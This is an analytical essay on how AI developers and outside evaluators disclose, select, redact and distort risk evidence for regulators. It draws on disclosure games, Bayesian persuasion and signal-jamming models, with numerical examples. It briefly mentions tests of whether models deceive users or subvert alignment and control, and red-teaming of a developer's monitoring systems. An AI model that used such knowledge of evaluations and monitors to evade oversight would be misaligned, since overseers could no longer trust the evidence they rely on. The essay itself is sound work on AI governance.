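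*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which senders chose verifiable evidence from a larger pool. The results confirmed the theory's main qualitative predictions and suggested that distortion came more from selection than from concealment. If that holds for AI, a regulator should worry more about a developer that publishes only its most striking results than about one that publishes nothing.

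### Listeners who trust silence too much

Unraveling depends on skeptical receivers. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether people are skeptical enough in a simple laboratory game. Senders chose whether to reveal private information, and receivers then judged what it was. Senders revealed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, but many receivers weren't skeptical enough about what senders withheld, at least without repeated feedback.

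Unraveling stops short when receivers guess too high after silence. Suppose the sender knows a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and gains from a higher guess. In theory, the receiver should guess 1 after silence. If the receiver guesses 2.5 instead, the sender does best to hide 1 and 2 and reveal the rest. The hidden numbers average 1.5, so the receiver's guess after silence is too high by 1 on average.

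Jin and colleagues also asked senders and receivers what they expected. How much senders withheld depended closely on how they thought receivers would respond, and those expectations were accurate on average. Receivers' actions largely matched their own beliefs. So the main problem seems to be that receivers misread silence, and senders took advantage of it.

In the 20% example, the same mistake would make a minimiser's evidence worthless. A regulator that keeps its estimate at 20% after silence never takes the precaution, so its expected loss rises from 0.44 to 0.60, which is what it would be if the developer had no evidence to show. The mistake is harmless if the developer is an alarmist, because the regulator would not take the precaution after silence anyway.

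People may be even less alert to gaps in a partial disclosure. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports an experiment that raised the number of attributes a sender could disclose from one to two. Senders revealed more unfavorable information because they expected receivers to be suspicious of anyone who disclosed only one, but receivers didn't become more suspicious. Readers of a developer's report may similarly overlook a missing section on biological risk if the section on hacking is thorough.

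Feedback might correct these mistakes, but the public seldom learns what an AI developer left out. A regulator that can inspect some silent developers has a better chance of learning what silence usually means.

### What AI developers publish and withhold

AI developers often have good reasons to stay silent. Full details of an unpatched security flaw would help criminals, and describing a company's safeguards might show attackers how to get around them. Developers may also want to keep information from rivals.

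A security exception weakens the inference from silence, even when the developer uses it honestly. Suppose a minimiser holds conclusive evidence 70% of the time, as before, but half of its evidence of safety reveals too much about its safeguards to publish. It is then silent about 65% of safe models instead of 30%. Its silence raises the regulator's belief that a model is dangerous to 28% instead of 45%, which is too low to justify the precaution. An alarmist that can't publish half of its evidence of danger is silent about 65% of dangerous models, so its silence lowers that belief only to 14% instead of 7%.

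If the developer can show sensitive evidence to the regulator in private, it can no longer justify silence on security grounds, and the original figures of 45% and 7% apply again. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes such an arrangement for models that companies use for their own research and other sensitive work. Developers would publish summaries or redacted reports and give the details to regulators and trusted outside evaluators.

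Charnock and colleagues also help to separate plausible excuses from weak ones. They argue that information about how a company trains its models to behave well generally doesn't expose specific vulnerabilities, whereas details of its monitoring systems could. They identify four disclosures that offer large benefits at little risk to the company:

- which worrying behaviors it monitors, and how it plans to respond to them
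- how its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models
- what safety measures apply to the internal models
- what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews, and how

Silence on these four points is harder to justify by the drawbacks of disclosure, and a developer can hardly claim not to know which behaviors it monitors. A regulator that suspects a developer of understating danger should therefore treat this silence as stronger evidence than a refusal to publish a monitoring system's design. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic disclosed detailed test results for its Mythos model, including a large jump in hacking ability, before releasing it. Developers can therefore publish a good deal about dangerous capabilities, though what they publish may not be representative.

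Readers learn more from a redaction than from an omission, because a redaction shows that the developer is withholding something, though perhaps for a good reason. METR also has the right to state whether any finding in its review of Anthropic depended significantly on redacted material, so readers who trust METR don't need to guess whether the hidden passages would overturn its conclusions.

If unraveling worked perfectly, a law against lying would be enough, because developers would volunteer everything else. In practice, lawmakers also require disclosure. According to Charnock and colleagues, California's SB 53 requires quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, and New York's RAISE Act requires confidential ones. But SB 53 doesn't specify what developers must disclose about their internal models, so they can choose what to report.

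Outsiders may also be unable to check what developers report. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if nobody else has access to them, though they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record can be used against them later. An unverifiable report is closer to cheap talk with a possible penalty than to the evidence in Grossman's model. Outsiders can check more when developers give them access. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

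Greater pressure to disclose can also backfire. Charnock and colleagues cite METR's concern that companies might examine their own practices less closely to avoid having to publish unfavorable findings. If 70% of minimisers hold conclusive evidence, a regulator can infer a lot from their silence. But if the pressure leads them to test less and that share falls to 40%, silence raises the regulator's belief in the danger only to 29%, and the regulator no longer takes the precaution.

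## Choosing the test that produces the warning

A developer that had to publish every test result could still influence its listeners by choosing which test to run. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) shows how much a sender can gain this way when the receiver knows how the test works and hears the true result.

In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction and a judge wants the right verdict. Both put the chance of guilt at 30%, and the judge convicts if it reaches 50%. Without an investigation, the judge acquits. An investigation that always found the truth would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor does better with one that incriminates every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones. Half of the people it incriminates are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so the conviction rate rises to 60%. The judge knows that half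 of these convictions are wrong but has no better way to use the findings.

### An alarmist's best test

In the running AI example, 20% of models are dangerous. A precaution carries a loss of 1 and unguarded danger a loss of 3, so a regulator takes the precaution if the chance of danger is at least one third. An alarmist developer does best with a test that flags every dangerous model and half of the safe ones.

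| Safe models the test flags | Alarms per 100 models | Belief after an alarm | Precautions per 100 models | Regulator's expected loss per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | – | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0% | 20 | 100% | 20 | 0.20 |
| 25% | 40 | 50% | 40 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 60 | 33% | 60 | 0.60 |
| 60% | 68 | 29% | 0 | 0.60 |

No test can persuade the regulator more than 60% of the time. Under Bayes's rule, the beliefs a test produces must average to the prior, which is 20% here. If an alarm raises the belief to one third and an all-clear lowers it to zero, alarms can make up at most 60% of results, since 60% of one third is 20%. Kamenica and Gentzkow solve the general problem the same way, by looking for the sender's favorite set of beliefs that average to the prior.

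The developer reports the alarm truthfully, the alarm is twice as likely for a dangerous model as for a safe one, and the regulator takes precautions in response. Yet the regulator's expected loss is 0.60, the same as with no test. For every 100 models, the precautions prevent a loss of 60 from the dangerous ones but add a loss of 60 themselves.

The all-clear from this test is always correct, because the developer has no reason to let a dangerous model pass. A minimiser biases its test in the opposite direction. If the loss from unguarded danger is 30, the regulator takes precautions by default, and the minimiser wants to persuade it not to. The minimiser's best test passes every safe model and about 14% of dangerous ones, so its alarms are always correct. The regulator then skips the precaution for 83% of models, but its expected loss is still 1, the same as if it always took the precaution.

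Real tests also make mistakes that the developer can't remove. But an alarmist can still add false alarms, for instance by lowering the score that counts as dangerous, until the regulator gains nothing from the test.

### What the result depends on

The regulator has to know how often the test flags safe models. If the design were secret, an alarmist would choose a test that flags everything, and a regulator that expected this would ignore the alarms. The developer also has to run the test only once and publish the result. If it could secretly run the test twice, with independent errors, and report an alarm if either run produced one, it would flag 75% of safe models. After an alarm, the regulator would then put the probability that the model is dangerous at only 25%, too low to act on.

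An evaluator that knows how a test works can discount a weak one. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued from an internal survey about how people used its model that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) concluded in May that the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own evaluations. The regulator should discount a weak test whether or not the developer chose it for its weakness.

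The alarmist must also know how much evidence the regulator needs. Suppose it thinks the regulator's threshold is equally likely to be one third or one half. A test that flags half of safe models would persuade the regulator only if the threshold is one third, so it would lead to precautions for 30% of models on average. A test that flags a quarter of safe models would persuade the regulator in either case and lead to precautions for 40%, so the alarmist chooses this more accurate test. A regulator whose threshold is one third then has an expected loss of 0.40 instead of 0.60.

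A regulator can get a better test by announcing that it will ignore any test that flags more than 10% of safe models. The alarmist does best to comply, because it prefers 28 precautions per 100 models to none, and the regulator's loss falls to 0.28. But the regulator has to keep its word. If a developer offered a test that flags 40% of safe models, the regulator would be tempted to make an exception, because acting on the alarms would give it a lower loss (0.52) than ignoring them.

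The prosecutor and the judge also start from the same belief. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) drops this assumption, and one of its examples is a drug company that chooses which animal tests to run first. An AI developer may start out more worried than the regulator. A developer that puts the chance of danger at 60% expects three quarters of the slanted test's alarms to be true, while a regulator that puts it at 20% expects only a third to be true. The developer could therefore choose a test with many false alarms and sincerely believe most of its warnings.

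### When the sender can alter the report

People who commission a test can often influence the reported result. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) models a sender who publicly commissions a test and, with some probability, can replace the result with any message. The receiver can't tell whether the sender has replaced it.

In their example, a head of state wants a firm to invest as much as possible and commissions a report from the central bank. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm makes a large investment, worth 2 to the leader, if it is at least 75% sure that the economy is good. It invests nothing if it is more than 75% sure that the economy is bad, and otherwise makes a small investment, worth 1. If the bank is fully independent, the leader commissions a report that is right 75% of the time. A favorable report leads to a large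 investment. An unfavorable one leaves the firm indifferent between a small investment and none, and it makes the small one. The leader gets 1.5 on average, and the firm earns no more than it would without a report.

Suppose the leader can dictate the report a third of the time. Good news from the same report would no longer justify a large investment, so the leader commissions a fully accurate one. Investment averages 1.33, and the firm's expected profit rises from 0.25 to 0.33. Lipnowski and colleagues call this "productive mistrust". If the leader could dictate the report any more often, even a fully accurate official report would not justify a large investment. The leader's payoff would drop abruptly to 1, and the firm's expected profit would return to 0.25.

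A regulator that could choose between monitoring a model, restricting it and banning it might benefit from mistrust in the same way. In the 20% example, the regulator can only take the precaution or not, and mistrust doesn't help it. An alarmist that can sometimes dictate an alarm commissions a more accurate test to compensate, but just as many safe models end up with an alarm.

| Chance that the developer dictates the report | Safe models the official test flags | Safe models that get an alarm | Precautions per 100 models | Regulator's expected loss per model |
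|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 60 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 44% | 50% | 60 | 0.60 |
| 25% | 33% | 50% | 60 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 60 | 0.60 |
| Above 50% | Any share | More than 50% | 0 | 0.60 |

A regulator that judged developers only by the accuracy of their official tests would therefore favor those with the most power to interfere.

The regulator does better if someone who shares its aims chooses the test. A perfectly accurate test that nobody interferes with reduces the regulator's loss to 0.20. If an alarmist developer dictates a quarter of the reports, the loss is 0.40, which is still lower than the loss from an honest report of a test the developer chose. If the regulator knows which reports the developer dictated, it can ignore them, and the loss falls to 0.30.

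Interference does more damage when the test is imperfect. The earlier test flags 90% of dangerous models and 30% of safe ones. If the evaluator has only that test, and an alarmist secretly dictates a quarter of the reports, the alarms become too weak as evidence to act on.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both gave outside evaluators more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what the six evaluators publish. But it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

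Anthropic had more formal power over an earlier METR review but used it less. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions. METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. Greater access probably explains much of the difference, since evaluators who see more confidential information have more to leave out.

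Despite the redactions, METR could still freely state its main conclusions about risk, and it listed important evidence that it couldn't discuss. But the redactions made those conclusions harder for readers to check, which matters because METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists don't have to rely on the evaluators' judgment. Cotra adds that this would make it harder for companies to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators.

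Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks METR is already too close to Anthropic. Gyges cites METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. An evaluator that feared losing its access might soften its findings even if the company never edited them. METR's criticism of Anthropic's August risk report is some evidence against this, though outsiders can't know what a fully independent evaluator would have written.

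### Outside evaluators at OpenAI

Altman promised in September that evaluators would get employee-like access at OpenAI too. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company then published four areas and seven principles that it wanted assessors to follow. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

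Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month study in which six people examined whether models try to subvert attempts to align or control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of some of OpenAI's alignment tests and says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes further terms, including those on Apollo's redactions.

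| Arrangement | Access | What the developer can keep out of the report | What the evaluator can tell readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like | Certain sensitive findings | Whether Anthropic made redactions, and whether any finding depended significantly on them |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Agreed access for four research questions | Confidential information, and what employees say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently | How redactions and refusals to attest limit its conclusions |
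| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models and tests, with OpenAI deciding on any further requests | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results on models used only inside the company | Which requests OpenAI declined, and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions |

METR seems freer to choose its tests at Anthropic than the assessors are at OpenAI, though the assessors at OpenAI do have some choice. OpenAI picked its largest reinforcement learning run for METR to examine, and METR sets its own priorities within that run. Transluce can also run some of its own tests on the models it has access to. Goodfire's work is less like an independent check, because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

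An assessment with a narrow scope can miss problems that nobody thought to include. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, but that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to employees it hadn't approved in advance.

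The stage at which evaluators test a model also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face breach, because that problem arose much earlier in development. A minimiser could therefore avoid bad news even from an accurate test by offering only the finished model. The new OpenAI assessments also cover training and internal use, but Transluce can't publish its findings on internal-only models. Its unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

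These redaction rights can let a company remove unfavorable evidence from an evaluator's report but not insert an alarm, so they are more useful to a minimiser than to an alarmist. Apollo's terms limit this by ruling out redactions made simply because a finding is unfavorable. The right to describe restrictions also helps, because readers who know that a company interfered can allow for it. In the example, that knowledge reduced the regulator's loss from 0.40 to 0.30.

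OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This can be reasonable for security flaws, but a delay can make even an unaltered report less useful. Suppose a perfectly accurate report arrives after half of the harm from a dangerous model has occurred. The precaution still adds 1 to the regulator's loss but now prevents a loss of only 1.5, so the regulator's expected loss is 0.50. The delay reduces the value of the report from 0.40 to 0.10.

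## Hidden effort that distorts the evidence

An evaluator can promptly publish every result of an accurate test and still mislead readers who don't know how hard the testers worked to get them. Economists call this signal jamming, hidden effort by a sender that shifts the evidence a receiver uses to infer the true state of the world.

Suppose a developer tests whether its model can break into a computer network. If the developer reports a break-in that never happened, it is lying. If it leaves out failed tests, it is disclosing selectively. If it announces beforehand that the target will be easy, it is choosing its test openly, as in Bayesian persuasion, and readers can take that into account. The developer is jamming the signal if the break-in is real and the report lists every result, but readers don't know that ten engineers spent a month building tools to help the model.

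### Price wars, earnings and careers

The term "signal jamming" comes from a theory of predatory pricing. In Fudenberg and Tirole's *A "Signal-Jamming" Theory of Predation* (1986), a newcomer uses its first profits to judge whether a market is worth staying in. An established firm depresses those profits so that the newcomer can't tell how good the market is. Rasmusen, in *Signal Jamming and Limit Pricing* (1997), points out that in the original models the established firm doesn't know the size of the market either. A developer can likewise distort the evidence about a danger it doesn't understand, without making a false statement.

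*Predatory Pricing* gives a numerical example. A newcomer believes there is a 30% chance that demand is high, which would bring it $50,000, and a 70% chance that demand is low, which would bring it $10,000. Entering costs $30,000, more than the expected $22,000, so it stays out unless it can learn more. A trial in one town costs $5,000. If the trial reveals demand, the newcomer enters only when demand is high and makes $1,000 on average after paying for the trial. If the established firm cuts its prices in that town, the trial reveals nothing and the newcomer stays out.

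Something similar may have happened when Procter & Gamble began selling Folger coffee in a few eastern US cities in 1971. General Foods, which led the eastern market with Maxwell House, responded by selling below cost in those cities, and Procter & Gamble took eight years to complete its expansion in the East. The Federal Trade Commission dismissed the case against General Foods because it found the company lacked market power. Effort doesn't always have to be hidden to distort the evidence. Procter & Gamble could see the price cuts but couldn't tell how its coffee would have sold without them.

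*Signal Jamming in Repeated Games* reports a laboratory experiment in which established firms jammed more when future profits mattered more to them, as theory predicts. But newcomers also stayed out of the market by mistake when nobody was jamming, so the mere possibility of distortion may lead people to disregard good evidence.

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, applies the idea to managers who care about the current share price. They can raise this year's earnings at the expense of next year's, for example by cutting back on customer service, and investors can't see them do it. Suppose the interest rate is 10%, a manager will soon sell a tenth of her shares, and investors treat half of any unexpected rise in earnings as permanent. Stein's formula implies that she will keep boosting this year's earnings until another dollar of them costs $1.83 next year. A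 manager who cared only about the firm's long-run value would stop at $1.10. Investors expect the inflation and correct for it, so they aren't misled, but they would make the same correction even if she hadn't inflated earnings.

*Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmstrom, 1999) describes a similar trap for employees. Employers judge a manager's talent by output, which also depends on luck and on effort they can't see. They allow for the effort they expect, so a manager who works less than that looks less talented. *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects some errors in the mathematics, but the results stay qualitatively the same.

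### When the receiver knows the motive

The same structure fits a developer whose test results go to a regulator:

evidence = danger + hidden effort + noise

Suppose a model's danger is measured relative to the average model's. It follows a bell curve with a variance of 1, and the noise follows one with a variance of 0.5. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) The developer's payoff rises by x for each unit increase in the regulator's response, so x is the strength of the developer's motive. An effort of e lowers that payoff by e²/2.

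A regulator that knows x can work out how much effort to expect. It subtracts that amount and gives the rest of the evidence a weight of β:

response = β × (evidence − expected effort)

Danger contributes 1 of the 1.5 units of variance in the evidence, so the best weight is 1/1.5, or 0.67. A little more effort raises the response at a rate of β, which is worth βx to the developer, while its cost rises at a rate of e. The developer therefore stops where

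e = βx

With a motive of 1, the developer's effort is 0.67. The regulator subtracts that amount, so its response is as accurate as if the developer had made no effort. A third of the variance in danger remains unexplained, entirely because of noise. The effort lowers the developer's payoff by 0.22 and gains it nothing. If it stopped, though, the regulator would still subtract 0.67 and would respond 0.44 too weakly, and the developer would lose twice what it saved.

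This alarmist developer's test results explain two thirds of the variance, even though its cheap talk would convey nothing. The results remain informative because the developer's effort shifts them by the same amount whatever the danger is. A regulator that didn't suspect any effort would respond 0.44 too strongly.

The incentive to distort weakens as the regulator learns more. The regulator gives a second test of the same model a weight of only 0.40, and a third 0.29. If the developer cares only about the immediate response to each test, its effort falls in the same proportion. Holmstrom finds a similar decline as employers get to know a manager, but shows that the incentive persists if the manager's talent keeps changing. Similarly, a company that releases a new model every few months keeps creating uncertainty, which renews its incentive to distort the evidence.

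### When the motive is uncertain

Fischer and Verrecchia (2000) assumed that investors don't know how much a manager wants to raise or lower the share price. The manager in their model alters a report instead of working on a test, but the algebra is the same. Nguyen (2015) derives the result step by step in *Reporting Bias*.

Suppose the motive x varies between developers with a variance of 1. Since effort is βx, it now adds β² to the variance of the evidence. The regulator can subtract the average effort but not the difference between one developer and another, so that difference acts as extra noise. The best weight becomes

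β = 1/(1 + 0.5 + β²), or β³ + 1.5β = 1

The solution is a β of about 0.55, compared with 0.67 when the regulator knows the motive. The unexplained share of the variance in danger, 1 − β, therefore rises from 33% to 45%.

If the average motive to distort is 1, the regulator expects an effort of 0.55 and subtracts it from every developer's results. A developer with no motive to distort makes no such effort, but the regulator still subtracts 0.55, so the response to its results is 0.31 too weak on average. A developer with a motive of 2 makes twice the expected effort, and the response is 0.31 too strong.

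| Situation | Weight on the evidence | Variance in danger left unexplained | Average effort if the average motive is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator knows the motive | 0.67 | 33% | 0.67 |
| Motive uncertain | 0.55 | 45% | 0.55 |
| Motive uncertain, but the test has no noise | 0.68 | 32% | 0.68 |
| Motive uncertain, and the developer's gains are doubled | 0.44 | 56% | 0.88 |
| Motive uncertain, and effort is twice as costly | 0.63 | 37% | 0.31 |

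Learning the developer's motive helps the regulator here about as much as removing all the noise from the test would. In cheap talk, by contrast, a receiver can sometimes learn more from a moderately biased sender when it doesn't know the direction of the bias.

The developer also distorts the evidence more when the regulator knows its motive, because the regulator then gives the evidence more weight and the developer gains more by shifting it. *How Much Does The Market Know* (2019) describes this effect in company accounts. In the table, average effort rises from 0.55 to 0.67 when the regulator learns the motive, even though the regulator is better informed. The same study notes that managers distort less when investors have other information, because investors then rely less on the report. Independent evidence about a model should similarly weaken its developer's incentive to distort.

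Higher stakes make the evidence less informative about danger and more informative about developers' motives. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows this for a broad class of models. In this example, when developers gain twice as much from a stronger response, the evidence explains 44% of the variance in danger instead of 55%, and 34% of the variance in motives instead of 17%. A test is therefore likely to be less informative about danger when its result decides whether a company may release its model than when it is run for research.

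### How effort changes a model's results

People who test AI models decide how long the model may work, which tools it gets, how they phrase the task and how many attempts they allow. Outsiders rarely see all of these choices. Several studies, most from 2026, measured how much such choices affect the results.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that models did substantially better in several fields, including cybersecurity, when they could generate more text while working on a problem. Newer models make better use of a high limit, so a test with a fixed limit can increasingly understate what they can do.

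A model's test results also depend on its scaffold, or harness, the software that gives it tools and organizes its work. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), one AI model built harnesses for another. The second model's average accuracy was 71% when the builder used its lowest effort setting and 86% when it used its highest. In the tests reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the choice of scaffold mattered at least as much as the model's own effort setting once the model had nearly mastered the tasks.

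A few words of encouragement in a prompt can change the result. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), adding an appeal to perform well improved the output in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task. Simple questioning can also miss information in a model that stronger methods bring out, as *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) found.

The number of attempts has a less predictable effect. If a model succeeds in 10% of independent attempts, it will succeed at least once in five attempts 41% of the time. But models often repeat their mistakes. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), taking the best of five attempts brought only about two fifths of the improvement expected from independent attempts. At that rate, the 10% would rise to about 22%. A reader who knew the testers had allowed five attempts, but assumed the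 attempts were independent, would correct for far too much.

Extra effort doesn't always raise a model's score. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a larger budget raised success on offensive hacking tasks but made no meaningful difference on defensive ones. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that a much larger budget barely improved one model's results even on a set of hacking tasks. A regulator therefore can't correct for effort by subtracting the same amount from every score.

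### Pushing too hard and not hard enough

An alarmist has reason to push a model as hard as possible, and a minimiser to stop early. The algebra above treats the two alike, but in practice finding everything a model can do costs more than running a short test with basic tools, because it takes skilled staff and computing power. A weak test also looks much like an ordinary one, so the minimiser can easily blame its limits on a tight schedule.

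An alarmist can raise a model's results on a capability test only so far. Better tools and more attempts can bring out an ability the model has, but the gains eventually level off unless the testers start doing part of the work themselves. A minimiser faces no comparable limit, because testers who hardly try may find nothing at all. A regulator that knows little about how a developer ran a capability test should therefore probably worry more about understatement than overstatement.

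The opposite may hold for tests of how a model chooses to behave, such as whether it deceives its users. Testers invent the scenarios and can keep changing the details until the model misbehaves. If a model misbehaves in one scenario out of a hundred, a team that tries 200 independent scenarios has an 87% chance of seeing it misbehave at least once, compared with 5% for a team that tries five. As with selected test results, readers need to know how many scenarios the testers tried.

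### Why hard testing can still be right

Many evaluators would object to calling this distortion, because testing a model hard is good practice. Criminals who want to misuse a model will also build tools for it and try repeatedly, so a less demanding test would make the model look safer than it is. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* makes the related point that a low score may reflect the test's restrictions instead of the model's ability.

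Holmstrom's model supports part of this objection. The manager's hidden effort benefits the employer, even though the manager does it to look talented. A developer that wants to cause alarm may likewise find a dangerous capability that a less motivated team would have missed. The regulator benefits from that discovery whatever the developer's motive.

The objection justifies the effort, but it doesn't justify hiding it. A regulator needs to know how a model performs with the level of effort a real attacker could make. A high score that took a month of expert work is more worrying if the likely attackers are governments than if they are teenagers. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* recommends reporting capability at a range of computing budgets and stating the test's other rules. Readers can then find the budget that matches the threat they fear and see whether the score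 is still rising at the highest one.

If a developer reports its effort, the regulator subtracts the actual amount instead of the average, and the unexplained variance falls from 45% back to 33%. Extra effort then no longer changes the regulator's response, so the developer's only reason for it is to learn more about the model.

### What limits jamming

A developer could falsify its report of effort, though it would risk penalties for misreporting. Complete logs are harder to fake and let outsiders do their own calculations. *Beyond Success Rate* replayed finished test runs to see which would still have succeeded with a limit of $0.80 per task. Given the logs of a developer's most ambitious tests, an evaluator could similarly estimate what the model would have achieved on a smaller budget. The logs of a short test, however, don't show what a longer one would have found.

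Fixed protocols make hidden effort harder. A regulator and a developer can agree on the budget, tools, scenarios and number of attempts before testing starts. In the table, doubling the cost of effort reduces the unexplained variance from 45% to 37%. Stein's work suggests a weakness in this approach. Managers are least likely to cut the investments that company accounts show most clearly. Similarly, if a protocol fixes the number of attempts but not the harness, a developer may put its effort into the harness. Protocols also go out of date, because a budget that was generous for last year's models may be too small for this year's.

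A regulator can also rely more on evidence that developers can't easily influence, even if it is less precise. Suppose a second test has a noise variance of 0.8 instead of 0.5, but developers' effort cannot change its results. It leaves 44% of the variance in danger unexplained, slightly less than the more precise test that developers can influence. However, a score may also stay the same because the test is far too hard or too easy for the model, in which case the score is weak evidence about the danger.

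Finally, the regulator can promise to react less strongly to evidence that a developer can influence. Frankel and Kartik (2019) prove in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* that this makes decisions more accurate, because developers distort less when they have less to gain. In the running example, the best weight to commit to is 0.50 instead of 0.55. The regulator's expected loss falls only from 0.446 to 0.438, but Frankel and Kartik show that the gain can be much larger if the developers with the safest models are the most inclined to exaggerate. The promise is also hard to keep, because once developers have reduced their effort, the best weight rises to 0.57 and the regulator will be tempted to use it.

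## Reputation across repeated warnings

AI developers release new models every few months and often warn about them, so a regulator can compare a developer's earlier warnings with what happened next. A good record makes the next warning more credible, which also increases what the developer could gain from a false one.

### Trust earned on small matters

In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) modeled a receiver who doesn't know whether the sender is a friend with the same interests or an enemy with opposite ones. Senders become credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. Even an enemy may therefore tell the truth for a while, then use its reputation to deceive the receiver later.

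Suppose the receiver follows the sender's advice until it catches a lie, and then ignores the sender for good. The sender advises on four routine decisions and then a major one. On each routine decision, an enemy gains 1 by misleading the receiver and loses 1 by giving accurate advice. On the major decision, it gains 10 by misleading the receiver. An enemy that lies immediately gains 1 in total, while one that waits until the major decision to lie loses 4 and then gains 10, for a total of 6. If misleading the receiver on the major decision were worth only 4, the enemy would do better to lie at the start.

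If every enemy waits until the major decision to lie, a receiver who began with a 50% belief that the sender was a friend should still be at 50% after four accurate reports. If enemies instead lie on 40% of routine decisions, four accurate reports raise that belief to 89%. A good record is evidence of good motives only if a sender with bad motives would probably have spoiled it. A developer's accurate reports about minor flaws may therefore be weak evidence that it will be honest when a warning could decide a national law.

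Ettinger and Jehiel (2021), in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, tested a similar game in which one period counted for more than the others. About a quarter of the time, malevolent senders told the truth until that period and then lied. This tactic had a higher expected payoff than the other observed tactics. Most receivers weren't cautious in the key period if the sender hadn't lied before.

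### How honest mistakes protect liars

In Sobel's model, senders always know the truth, so a single false report exposes an enemy. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends the model to senders whose private information is noisy. A false report may then be an honest mistake, so an opportunist can mislead investors repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

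Suppose a friend's reports are right 80% of the time. An enemy with equally good information lies half the time, so its reports are right 50% of the time. One false report lowers the receiver's belief that the sender is a friend from 50% to 29%, but two accurate ones bring it back to 51%. An enemy that kept lying at this rate would lose trust on average, but it could regain it by lying less whenever its reputation was low.

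AI developers can use the same excuse, because tests for dangerous abilities are imprecise. Benabou and Laroque conclude that where honesty is hard to verify, markets may need limits on insider trading. A similar ban on share trading by a developer's staff around its danger announcements would remove one reason to mislead, and no one would have to judge whether a particular warning was sincere.

### How a correct warning can damage trust

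*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) replaced the enemy with an alarmist, a sender that always wants a stronger response. Unlike an enemy, who may also lie by reassuring, an alarmist lies only by warning, so every warning raises suspicion.

Suppose a model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and a developer's test is right 80% of the time. Half of developers are aligned and report the result honestly, while the other half are alarmists who always warn. The regulator later learns whether the model was dangerous and updates its belief about whether the developer is aligned.

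| What the regulator observes | Belief that the developer is aligned, if alarmists always warn | The same belief, if alarmists warn after only half of their negative tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% |
| A warning, before the truth is known | 33% | 40% |
| A warning that proves right | 44% | 47% |
| A warning that proves false | 17% | 25% |
| A reassurance, right or wrong | 100% | 67% |

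The warning lowers the belief that the developer is aligned from 50% to 33%, because alarmists warn twice as often as aligned developers. If the warning proves correct, the belief recovers only partly. An aligned developer with this test misses a fifth of real dangers and an alarmist misses none, so a correct warning is still slightly more typical of an alarmist. Ten correct warnings about ten dangerous models would lower the belief to about 10%, since an aligned developer would miss two of them on average.

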